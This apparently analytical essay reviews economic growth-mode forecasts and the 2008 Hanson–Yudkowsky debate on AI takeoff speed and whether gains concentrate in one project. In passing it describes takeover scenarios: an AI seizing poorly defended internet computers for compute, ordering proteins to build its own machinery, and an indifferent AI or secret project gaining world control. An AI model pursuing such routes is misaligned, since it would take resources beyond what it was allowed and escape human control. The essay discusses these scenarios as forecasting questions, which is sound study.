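Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble earlier ones. He had two economic cases and added a third from biology, treating the growth of the largest animal brains as the mode before hunting. The largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years from the time animals first became common until human ancestors appeared. The three speed-ups were about 160-fold, 240-fold and 150-fold. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

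The close agreement of these numbers is misleading. In the four-term sum, which fits nearly as well, the speed-ups are about 150-fold, 270-fold, 15-fold and 4-fold. Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time then range from less than three weeks (0.05 years) to four years. The regular pattern of hundredfold jumps appears only if one treats the 58-year term as an artefact of a slow transition, which may well be right but is a judgment about how to describe the data.

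The arrival date of the next growth mode is even less certain. The industrial era has already produced more doublings of world product than hunting or farming did. If it had lasted only as many doublings as either of them, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in 2072. Counting only the growth of each mode's own term gives dates between 2067 and 2120.

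Hanson also checked what his models would have forecast from data up to 1900. The four-term sum gave 35-fold growth over the following century, compared with the actual 37-fold. The CES version gave only 22-fold because it put the arrival of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020, though its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed. He concluded that the model was better at predicting growth rates than timing. This tests whether the model can extend a mode that has already begun, which is much easier than forecasting a new one.

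A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knew Hanson's figures for hunting and farming. The farming economy had grown about 246 times faster than the hunting economy, so another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of 3.7 years. The actual figure was about 15 years, or 6.3 if Hanson's fit is right. If the forecaster had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting, the predicted start of the next mode would have been more than a thousand years too late. The forecast would still have been better than extending the growth of the past few centuries, but the forecaster would have needed to know in advance which past changes counted as new modes.

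Hanson gave the forecast its best-known form in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). There he wrote that farming had sped growth up about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, and that a similar change would take the world economy from doubling every 15 years or so to doubling every "week to a month". Those numbers don't fit together:

| Current doubling time | After a 60-fold speed-up | After a 250-fold speed-up |
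|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 6.3 years | 5.5 weeks | 9 days |

The article's forecast of a week to a month is close to the second row, although the article quotes the starting point of the first. The second row is also inconsistent, because its 60-fold speed-up comes from dividing 900 years by 15. With a 6.3-year doubling time for the industrial mode, the speed-up would be more than 140-fold. The article's own numbers imply a forecast of three weeks to three months. Takeoff would still be very fast after this correction, since an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year.

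If the change were as gradual as the industrial revolution in relative terms, Hanson expected the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. It might then grow a million-fold in the next two years. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected a change within a century or so that would take less than five years and leave the economy doubling every month or faster.

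### Why machine labour could cause a new mode

The pattern doesn't identify a cause, so in IEEE Spectrum Hanson looked for an innovation large enough to start a new growth mode. He thought that in an economy, as in other complex systems, steady improvements to one part do less and less for the whole. Manufacturing made up less than 10% of US output, so even if nanotechnology made factories almost free to build and run, it would save roughly a tenth of the economy's costs, and could do so only once. Wages were about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and much of the rest was indirect payment for labour, so a cheap replacement for human work would affect almost everything.

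Hanson looked mainly to brain emulation for that replacement. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record the parts of every neuron, then build a computer model that responded to inputs as the original did. The project might cost many billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost thousands or less.

Machines had already been replacing workers for centuries without any such jump in growth. Hanson explained this by distinguishing substitutes from complements. A machine and a person are substitutes for any one task, but different tasks are mostly complements, so lowering the cost of one makes the others more valuable. For example, when machines took over much of car assembly in the 1920s, car designers' wages rose.

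He pictured all tasks as a landscape, with the ones people do best on the highest ground and a sea of machine tasks that rises as machines improve. So far the sea has risen slowly, and the tasks still on dry land have become more valuable. But an emulation would be roughly as good as a person at most things, so most of the remaining tasks would form a wide plateau. A small further fall in the cost of machines could then let them take over nearly all of those tasks.

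Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then speed up. A factory can make a machine worker much faster than people can raise and educate a child, which he thought could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing had been falling much faster than the economy was growing, so the cost of machine workers would fall at that faster rate. Finally, a larger computer industry would find improvements more quickly, since innovation is faster when more people use and study something.

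These reasons support a large speed-up, but they don't clearly support doubling times of weeks. Quadrupling the growth rate would cut a 15-year doubling time to about four years. In the 2000 paper, Hanson noted that computer hardware doubled every one to two years, and he cited formal models in which the economy's doubling time fell to "a year or so, or even much less". To get from a year to a few weeks, he relied mainly on the historical ratios.

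Hanson's argument requires machine workers that are about as capable as people and cheap to copy. They don't have to be smarter than people or able to redesign themselves. AI has since advanced mainly by training neural networks on data rather than by scanning brains, but such systems could fill the same role. A central question of the 2008 exchange was whether self-improving AI belongs in the same series as farming and industry.

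### Continuous acceleration

Growth modes are one way to describe how economic growth has sped up over history. In the main rival account, growth has accelerated more or less continuously, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only the more noticeable parts of a single curve.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave this account a mechanism. He started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. More people produce more ideas, and everyone benefits from them. He combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that better technology leads to more people until income per person is back at subsistence. The simplest form of the argument has three steps:

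1. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is less than 1.
2. If income per person stays at subsistence, population rises with technology, and its growth rate is 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of technology.
3. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, the growth rate of technology is proportional to P.

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, so dP/dt = c·P². This is the hyperbolic equation with p = 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. Kremer found that world population followed this pattern over most of history. He also found that, among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster technological progress.

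In Kremer's account, the economy is a feedback process in which people produce ideas and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. Extra people therefore raise the growth rate, whereas extra neutrons in Fermi's pile didn't change k. This makes economic history a closer match than the pile for an AI whose abilities help determine how fast it improves. Hanson's analogy therefore still involves thinking about feedback, even though his own model contains only a set of constant rates.

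Kremer's loop has since weakened because higher output no longer leads to a correspondingly larger population. According to United Nations figures that Roodman cites, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Hanson's machine workers would restore the loop, since their owners could use extra output to build more of them.

Roodman developed the continuous account into a statistical model in which the growth rate of world product, y, is roughly s·y^B, plus a constant and random shocks. B is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for Kremer's simple case, and any value above 0 leads to infinite output at a finite date. For data since 10,000 BC, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The latest doubling took 19 years, so the next ones would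 take 13, 9, 6 and so on, and all of them would be over by about 2060. Roodman's median date for the explosion is earlier, 2047, because his fitted model predicts faster growth than the world has recently had.

Roodman did not take the model's prediction of infinite output literally, because energy from the sun and the earth's interior limits what the economy can produce. In a variant of the model where production uses up natural resources, output collapses. He thought the result showed that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

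Hyperbolic models have a poor record of predicting dates. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s instead of speeding up. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the critical date at 2052, plus or minus ten years. Roodman's predicted date is also sensitive to the data. The median year of explosion was 2031 when he ended his series in 2000, and 2022 when he used DeLong's figures.

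Roodman's model fits poorly in the same periods that make growth modes attractive. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave a probability of only about 10% to output as high as that of 1820. Growth stayed above the model's central forecast during the industrial revolution and has fallen increasingly below it since 1960. Random noise should not produce such long runs of deviations. In a reply to Garfinkel, a critic of the continuous account, Roodman wrote that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic".

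### What the ancient figures can show

The two accounts differ most clearly on the farming era. If farming was a single growth mode, the doubling time should have stayed near 909 years until shortly before industry, whereas it should have fallen throughout if growth accelerated continuously. The next table shows the doubling times implied by the population figures DeLong lists. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so population is a reasonable substitute for output before then.

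| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 2,470 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 570 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 1,560 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 730 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 330 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 140 |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 85 |

Neither pattern is clear before 1500. Growth slowed sharply after AD 1, then sped up again. But if the population in AD 1 was 113 million instead of 170 million, the doubling times for the thousand years before and after that date would both be between 800 and 850 years, much as Hanson's model implies. An error of that size is well within the plus or minus 75% range for AD 1 in a database that Roodman used.

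The people who compiled the figures have been open about how rough they are. McEvedy and Jones said they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often", a line Roodman quotes in a plainer account of his work for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). DeLong warned in 1998 that agreement between different population estimates did not make them correct. In *The Practice & Scope of Economic History*, DeLong (2026) still introduces his longest-run numbers to students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

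In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He then used an equation like Kremer's to estimate an exponent measuring how strongly the growth rate of population depended on its level. When he started in 10,000 BC and added one data point at a time, the exponent was not significantly above zero until about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight produced a positive exponent, but mostly because of one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC.

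Garfinkel also showed why a good hyperbolic fit to the whole of history proves little. If there had been no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, the same equation would still give an exponent above zero, because the growth rate and the level would both have risen. Only acceleration before the industrial revolution can distinguish Kremer's account from a single jump, and that is the period with the worst data.

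This criticism doesn't establish that Hanson's modes are real. Among the alternatives, Garfinkel preferred an irregular history in each era, with a rough ceiling on growth rates. He leaned towards a one-off "phase transition" at the industrial revolution, partly because most economic historians describe it that way. He also pointed out that the revolution began in Britain, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people and comparable technology, made little technological progress, which is hard to square with a theory in which population drives invention.

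Prehistoric population data cast doubt on the size of Hanson's earlier transition, from hunting to farming. TerraDaily's *New research shows same growth rate for farming non farming prehistoric people* reports a study that found prehistoric farming and foraging populations both grew by about 0.04% a year over thousands of years, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. Forager populations can't have grown that fast for two million years, or there would have been far more foragers, so the hunting era probably included long periods of stagnation or decline as well as periods of much faster growth. If so, Hanson's 224,000-year doubling time for hunting is an average over very different conditions, and dividing it by farming's 909 years doesn't measure how much farming sped up population growth.

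### A law from two transitions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the view that growth accelerated continuously in the discussion of Garfinkel's post. He argued that a series of exponentials has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson's preferred model has eight parameters, while Roodman's has four, including one for the size of the random shocks. Christiano also thought the data since 1500, which are the best available, showed growth speeding up over several centuries, with no clean switch from one rate to another. Garfinkel replied that industry spread unevenly from country to country, so the world total needn't look like a neat combination of two exponentials even if there was a real break.

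Roodman objected that Hanson's model lacks a mechanism. Taken literally, the model implies that every mode was already present two million years ago and took time to grow large enough to notice. In the four-term sum, the industrial term doubles every 15 years and becomes the largest in 1903, so in AD 1000 it would have been about 60 doublings smaller, far less than the output of one person. Hanson suggested a more sensible reading, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. But his equations don't include such a threshold or determine where the next one would be.

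Growth may not have been steadily exponential even within the industrial era. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital don't explain, has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. In Philippon's model of the distant past, productivity follows straight lines whose slope occasionally changes, which keeps distinct eras but not Hanson's constant growth rates. Productivity is only one part of world product, so these findings don't directly refute the growth modes.

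The largest problem is that Hanson has only two economic transitions, and the size of the second could be about 60-fold or 140-fold depending on which industrial doubling time he uses. Two numbers are too few to show how much such jumps usually vary. Brain growth gives him a third jump, but brain size isn't economic output, and he included it after seeing the rest of the pattern. He could also have counted the 58-year term, which would have made the jumps much less regular.

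The two past jumps in the growth rate are more useful as evidence that large speed-ups can happen. Garfinkel, who was sceptical of hyperbolic growth, still thought that someone convinced of the episodic view should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, because there had already been two. Roodman noted that, like hyperbolic growth, a series of modes each a hundred times faster than the last reaches infinity in a finite time. If the next mode doubled the economy every two weeks and ended after ten doublings, its successor would begin within five months and double the economy every three or four hours. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the series before it reached infinity, probably within a few decades of the next transition.

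## Causal model against historical pattern: the 2008 exchange

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in 2008, Hanson argued from a historical pattern but had little mechanism to explain it, while Yudkowsky described a mechanism but had no numbers for it. They therefore spent much of the debate on what kind of evidence could support a forecast. Hanson repeatedly asked for the core argument, and Yudkowsky repeatedly went back to explain more of the background.

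### Choosing past cases or causes

Hanson described his method in *Outside View of Singularity*, posted on 20 June 2008, using a distinction from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. People taking an inside view imagine how events will unfold from the plans and obstacles of the case at hand, while people taking an outside view look at statistics for a reference class of similar past cases. Hanson thought people relied too much on inside views because they forget how fast errors build up in detailed reasoning. His reference class had four members: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He expected the reply that AI is an exception to the usual rules, as people had said of the dotcom economy.

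Yudkowsky did argue that AI was an exception, but he gave a general account of when exceptions arise. In "The Weak Inside View" he divided forecasting problems by how well people understand their parts:

- If every part behaves predictably, one can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket.
- If a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic about it, the outside view works best.
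- If the underlying causes have changed, the outside view only leads to arguments about which past cases are similar. The best remaining method is a "weak inside view", in which one pictures the causes and draws loose conclusions only where the evidence is lopsided.

Yudkowsky used Moore's law as an example. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the work, he argued, progress should speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much. Extending the old trend would assume that the engineers had no effect on it. He thought Hanson was making this mistake with growth modes, and asked him why the earlier transitions had been similar and whether the same causes were still at work.

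This criticism was only partly fair, since Hanson did have a causal argument about cheap machine labour and used the historical pattern mainly to estimate economic doubling times of weeks.

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson rejected the contrast between deep causes and superficial trends. He argued that a useful abstraction keeps the details relevant to the purpose, and that no feature is deep in itself. For example, the radius and friction of a hammer's handle matter to someone who wants to know whether it is comfortable to hold, while the hammer's texture and colour matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Growth economists study systems whose capacity depends mainly on accumulated knowledge, and thousands of researchers had tested their concepts over decades. Hanson argued that, in those terms, humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to a self-improving AI.

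Yudkowsky answered that the grouping was itself in dispute, and that using one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He noted that one can predict hemlock will kill Socrates either from the deaths of other people who drank it or from chemistry, which shows that it will disable his muscles. The chemical argument would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. It would also show which past cases were relevant, so a good outside view depends on some inside view about causes.

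Yudkowsky was right that this is a weakness of Hanson's list, which includes only events that changed the growth rate. But Yudkowsky's choice of cases is no more neutral. He would compare self-improving AI only with the dawn of life, and only to show how large an event it might be. No observer could have predicted life by extending the trends of the lifeless universe. The example shows that trends can fail completely, but he chose it because the trend failed, so it is weak evidence of how often trends fail.

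Hanson argued in "Test Near, Apply Far" that new concepts are easy to invent, so people should test them where there is plenty of data before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted human intelligence. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. People who follow his rule can therefore fail to predict the most important event of an era, though an untested concept might not have predicted it either.

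The next day Yudkowsky added a more precise objection, that the same history can support several theories. Moore's law might describe progress over time, progress per dollar of rapidly rising investment, or progress per unit of thinking by researchers. All three fit the past, but they lead to different forecasts for the case that matters here, in which computers do the research.

Yudkowsky had also claimed that economists largely ignored where discoveries come from. He retracted this after Hanson and a commenter pointed him to endogenous growth theory, which tries to explain innovation, but he read some of it and was still unimpressed. In one model, new ideas come from combining old ones. If people combine them three at a time, 100 ideas give 161,700 possible combinations, so there are soon far more ideas than anyone can explore. Yudkowsky objected that growth data could test only the conclusion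 that ideas outnumber the people exploring them, and not the account of how people think of ideas. The objection seems fair, because an AI would change how ideas are thought of, which the economists had not tested.

### Testing the theory against history

Yudkowsky's theory concerned what he called optimisation processes, which reliably produce things that would almost never arise by chance. Natural selection and human intelligence are both examples. In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", posted in June, he distinguished the process, or meta level, from its products, or object level. The products usually don't change the process. Natural selection made cats, which don't redesign natural selection, and people invented science without redesigning the brain that invented it. Occasionally a product does improve the process, as sex did in biology, and then "everything proceeds faster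 from there". An AI that could rewrite all its own code could change every part of its optimisation process.

The same day, Hanson turned this into a testable ranking in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism":

| Kind of change | Examples | Speed-up the theory should predict |
|---|---|---|
| A new dominant optimisation process | Natural selection, human culture, self-redesigning AI | Largest |
| An improvement to the process | Cells, sex, writing, science | Much smaller |
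| An invention that opens the way to others | Other key inventions | Smaller still |

He then compared the ranking with the record. One source listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them improved the process, and none introduced a new one. Human culture was barely noticeable beside them. In the more recent data, the speed-ups from humans, farming and industry were similar in size, but the theory seemed to imply that the human speed-up should be much larger than the other two.

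Writing and scientific thinking didn't fit well as causes of farming and industry either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Hanson thought people had started farming once they knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and he guessed that the new element was networks of specialists.

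Hanson admitted that the fossil record was too poor for a close match. His growth figures are also too uncertain for this test. The speed-up from hunting to farming depends on two doubtful population estimates for the whole hunting era, so the similar size of the jumps is weak evidence against any theory.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into the post, and said he hadn't thought of farming when listing major innovations. He now suggested that farming mattered because it supported a hundred times as many people (though perhaps thinking slightly worse because they were badly fed) and because crop surpluses later led to cities, specialists and writing. Hanson asked why a future change to the process should be expected to cause a speed-up if past changes had no clear connection with past speed-ups.

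In November Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in "Observing Optimization". He wanted to measure how quickly a process finds better designs, and population growth can be a bad guide to that. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting, it will replace the old kind. But if the supply of rabbits is fixed, there will be fewer wolves, even though each one hunts better. To see how sexual reproduction affected evolution, he would look at how fast new adaptations replaced old ones and how much genetic complexity a species could maintain.

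The wolf example is sound, and it justifies not tying the theory too closely to the growth data. But Hanson remarked that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he had better have some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that he needed much less data to ask whether a smooth takeoff was likely than to predict a doubling time. That would be reasonable if the qualitative conclusion were obvious, but it was what they were arguing about.

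Yudkowsky and Hanson came closer on what determines the pace of progress. Yudkowsky explained that it depends on how many good improvements are within reach, what resources are available for finding them, and how efficiently the process uses those resources. An ordinary invention can therefore have a huge effect if it makes many others possible. Hanson agreed, and allowed that changes to the process might well be bigger than average. They still disagreed over Yudkowsky's claim about a process that improves itself.

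### Flat or FOOM

Yudkowsky had made his "flatline or FOOM" claim briefly in a comment on "AI Go Foom", Hanson's attempt to summarise his position. He set out the reasoning behind it on 1 December:

1. Natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant force, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate.
2. Human brains then stayed roughly constant, and knowledge and technology grew exponentially or faster.
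3. An AI that redesigns itself feeds the products of thinking back into the design of the thinker.
4. Such a loop should either run out of improvements or accelerate far beyond a human pace. A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right amount of diminishing returns.

He supported the first premise with comparative anatomy. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large. Evolution also didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Returns to better brain design therefore don't seem to have fallen sharply on the way to human intelligence.

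This is useful evidence, but it covers only intelligence up to the human level and evolution's blind search through genes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that deliberate design might have diminishing returns where evolution didn't, but thought this unlikely. The second premise is weaker because, although each brain stayed the same, the number of brains and the money behind them grew enormously. That growth could hide diminishing returns, as rising investment does in Yudkowsky's own alternative reading of Moore's law.

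The fourth step also leaves out a wide range of cases. In the standard growth equation, dA/dt = c·A^p, any p between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. If p is 0.5 and growth starts at 10% a year, the first three doublings take about 8, 12 and 17 years. Only steady exponential growth needs an exact value of p, which is 1. Yudkowsky had a better argument about speed. He said there is no particular reason for a process running on computers to advance at a pace that suits people. This argument concerns the size of c, and changing c doesn't create a threshold.

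His argument also relied on the AI gaining more computing power. In "Hard Takeoff" he imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more. If ten thousand times the computing power makes it improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which gives each neutron more chances to cause a fission. Because of such windfalls and sudden insights, he thought no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff. The commenter who thought the Fermi story suited Hanson better therefore had a point.

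Hanson had already explained, in "Stuck In Throat" on 30 November, that he found the growth rate hardest to believe. An AI that doubled its abilities in an hour would be far out of line with past growth and with what most AI researchers had told him to expect. He accepted that a mind's architecture could affect its rate of improvement, but doubted that anyone would soon find one that made so much difference. He also questioned whether a single measure of "smarts" could describe many different AIs. The speed mattered to him because the doubling time would be much shorter than the time rivals would need to react.

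### Whether the gains stay in one place

The two analogies suggest different answers about who would benefit from a takeoff. A nuclear pile is a single object sustained by the neutrons that stay inside it, whereas farming and industry spread from one people to another. Hanson considered this part of the disagreement at least as important as speed.

In *Outside View of Singularity*, he argued that early adopters had gained less of an advantage with each transition, for three reasons. The economy now doubles within fewer generations, which leaves a successful group less time to outbreed the rest before others catch up. People have become better at sharing information, so they can copy an innovation instead of losing out to those who have it. Groups that depend on one another also find it harder to displace one another. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of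 western Europe, while western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders.

Hanson's argument about generations may well reverse for AI, as he partly acknowledged when he called it sensitive to changes in generation times. By his figures, the farming economy doubled in about 36 human generations of 25 years, and the industrial economy doubles in less than one. But a program can be copied in minutes, so an AI could go through many generations in a single doubling. His case rests mainly on sharing and interdependence.

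#### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson illustrated this on a familiar scale with his imaginary company, UberTool, whose plan depended on keeping its best tools to itself. He said Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying such a plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

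Engelbart had the right vision years before almost anyone else, but it gave his team no lasting lead. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible, a small team of AIs would be any different.

Yudkowsky was at first astonished by the comparison with a computer mouse, but he took it more seriously after reading part of Engelbart's proposal. In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" he agreed that the plan would have failed, though for different reasons. A word processor helps with typing and rearranging text, but the writer still has to come up with the ideas. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work by a factor of ten, an expected 20% improvement would be only 2%. The team also depended on the outside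 world for most of its progress. If a firm makes only 1% of the advances it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds up its progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction.

Yudkowsky had used a figure of 10% for how much more productive modern computers made office workers. Hanson doubted the gain was that small, and asked why only changes to a mind's own design should count as "recursive". Yudkowsky replied that the relevant gains were those that helped make the next set of tools, and that most office work didn't help make them.

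Both men expected Engelbart to fail, so his failure isn't evidence for one view over the other. But in his answer Yudkowsky does give a condition for success, which is that one project must be able to do most of the research it depends on. This is much clearer than "recursive enough", and people can look for it.

#### What spreads gains and what concentrates them

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead in any round of innovation. The main ones sort roughly as follows:

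| Gains concentrate when | Gains spread when |
|---|---|
| Competitors start with very different resources | Competitors need inputs from one another |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Information leaks |
| A valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend | Competitors share standards and designs |
| Success depends on a few crucial design choices | Success depends on many small choices |
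| Laws stop competitors from sharing | Competitors own shares in one another |

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the original list. He added others, including how much the competitors' designs differ and how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the last factor, and didn't see why past success should help an AI more than it helps a team of people with good tools. They agreed on which factors mattered but disagreed about how those factors applied to AI.

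Yudkowsky's main precedent was the human brain. In "Surprised by Brains" he wrote a dialogue in which a sceptic insists that chimpanzees, which share 95% of our DNA, will be nearly as good as humans at trading ideas and so will keep up. Hanson replied that useful genes can't cross between species, so chimpanzees never had access to the improvements in human brains. But innovations spread among people by imitation, and he asked what would stop AI innovations from spreading the same way.

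In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described two barriers to the spread of improvements, one between AIs and one between AIs and people. Programs in 2008 had such different designs that developers almost never imported what another program had learned, and he expected improvements to stay inside the AI that made them. Even if many AIs traded improvements and advanced together, he argued, humans would be like a country "that no one can invest in", because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

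The barrier between AIs turned out to be much lower than he expected. Most leading systems now share one broad design, the transformer, and developers routinely build on networks that others have trained. The measured gaps between developers are a better guide to the height of this barrier than anything available in 2008. The barrier between AIs and people still stands, but it supports a takeoff shared among AIs that leaves humans behind, rather than a local takeoff. Hanson's evidence about leaks does little to exclude that outcome.

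#### Independence from the outside world

Even an AI that kept its improvements secret would need chips, electricity and materials. In "Dreams of Autarky", which quotes an essay he wrote in 1999, Hanson argued that futurists habitually overestimate how self-sufficient space colonies, factories and AIs can be. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but groups that trade also improve and stay well ahead.

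Yudkowsky thought advanced nanotechnology could change this. A factory that could build almost anything from atoms could also make its own parts and power supply. He was willing to believe that such factories would arrive gradually and in many countries, but he thought races would become less stable as each competitor depended less on others. If emulated researchers ran at ten thousand times human speed, a fifty-minute lead would equal almost a year of their work.

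Hanson answered that manufacturing has no general tendency to become local, and that the more an AI depended on distant factories, the harder it would be to build what it needed in secret. Yudkowsky suggested that it could order proteins by post and use them to make its own machinery. Hanson said he was only pointing out how extreme an intelligence this assumed, since a week-old AI would have to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. The AI therefore has to be overwhelmingly capable before it can do without trade. Yudkowsky could explain how it might stop depending on trade after a takeoff, but not how it would avoid depending on trade during the takeoff.

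#### Brain emulations as a test case

Hanson was more comfortable with brain emulations, and in "Emulations Go Foom" he described how a race to build them might go. Dozens of groups would try once the cost of a project with a 1% chance of success fell below a billion dollars. He doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. After the first success, most cost savings would come from many small improvements, and information would leak.

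Shulman objected that the first project could choose a few loyal experts and make millions of copies, who would start with the same aims and could work much faster than people. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideological movements split. Shulman answered that the project could test its copies thoroughly and restore them from saved versions if their values drifted.

Shulman also thought the first group with an efficient design would earn far more from its research spending than anyone else could. Miller pointed out that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed, so higher current earnings wouldn't give the leader a financial advantage. Shulman accepted this only for a world where lenders could trust contracts and governments wouldn't seize the technology. Shulman's argument is probably the best one for concentration in the whole exchange, because it depends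 on cheap copies, reliable loyalty and a modest lead rather than on an AI that redesigns itself.

Hanson worried that such talk could be self-fulfilling. In "Total Tech Wars" he argued that people can treat any large technology as a fight to the finish, and that if enough of them do, it becomes one. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen with technologies where sharing would keep competitors level, and he included nanotechnology among them. He considered AI different because one further discovery might let a single project take over, even after years of sharing. An AI indifferent to people, he thought, would gain far more from taking over than from trading. Hanson said he would need a very good argument to believe that AI was so unlike every earlier technology, and that he hadn't yet seen one.

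### The stated odds

Hanson put the probability of a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. The exchange contains few other probabilities. On 1 December Yudkowsky wrote that a fast, local jump in capability was "likely" at some point in the development of AI, which suggests a probability well above 10%.

Hanson was much less sure of his own growth series. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it didn't continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, which he called one or two bits of surprise.

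The two estimates are compatible, but together they show how little of Hanson's confidence came from the growth modes. If a local takeoff could happen only after the series broke down, he would have to give it less than a 2% to 4% chance even then to keep its overall probability below 1%. Growth rates can't justify a number that low, so it has to come from his evidence that innovations leak, that gains are usually small and numerous, and that competitors depend on one another. Someone could therefore reject his forecast of a doubling time of weeks and still share his doubts about a basement AI taking over the world.

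Shulman also asked Hanson to estimate the chance that a secret government project with a six-month lead in emulations would gain control of the world. Hanson replied but did not give an estimate.

### Concessions and later restatements

Both men made concessions, though neither changed his conclusion. Hanson accepted that architecture affects growth rates. He also accepted that if one group made the last breakthrough in emulation when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth, and might use that wealth to build military power if it thought it was at war. He disputed the premises of Yudkowsky's scenario, but agreed that if it were correct and nobody could stop other projects, the reasonable strategy would be to try to build a safe AI first.

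Yudkowsky gave up his claim about economists and allowed that nanotechnology might arrive smoothly. He also said that programmers might push an AI steadily up to average human ability without the AI being able to improve itself much, which would count against his view "to some degree". But he ruled out an AI continuing to improve smoothly past the level of a very smart human without ever understanding its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion.

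AI progress since then has been more gradual than sudden. Developers have improved their systems over years, in public and with rivals close behind, and those systems now do part of the research. Yudkowsky was more accurate about generality. He argued that an AI able to replace a person in one demanding job could learn many others, and today's leading systems are general. Hanson had guessed that brain emulations would come first, partly because most older AI researchers thought success by direct programming was many decades away.

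In February 2010 Hanson restated his position in a satirical post, "Is the City-ularity Near?" Land in and around New York was worth an estimated $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the city is organised, and nobody fully understands why it works. The post imagines that some brilliant theorists discover a deep theory of cities. They could build a perfect city, sell the land for trillions, use the money to improve the theory, and eventually conquer the world. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because cities work well when people get a great many details right, and that the same is true of minds.

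The comparison identifies a real crux, which is whether intelligence depends on a few big insights or on a mass of detail. It is less convincing about speed, because a mind could be as complicated as New York and still improve much faster. Developers can copy finished software and try out a thousand versions overnight, which builders can't do with a city, and training can find the details of a neural network without anyone having a theory of them.

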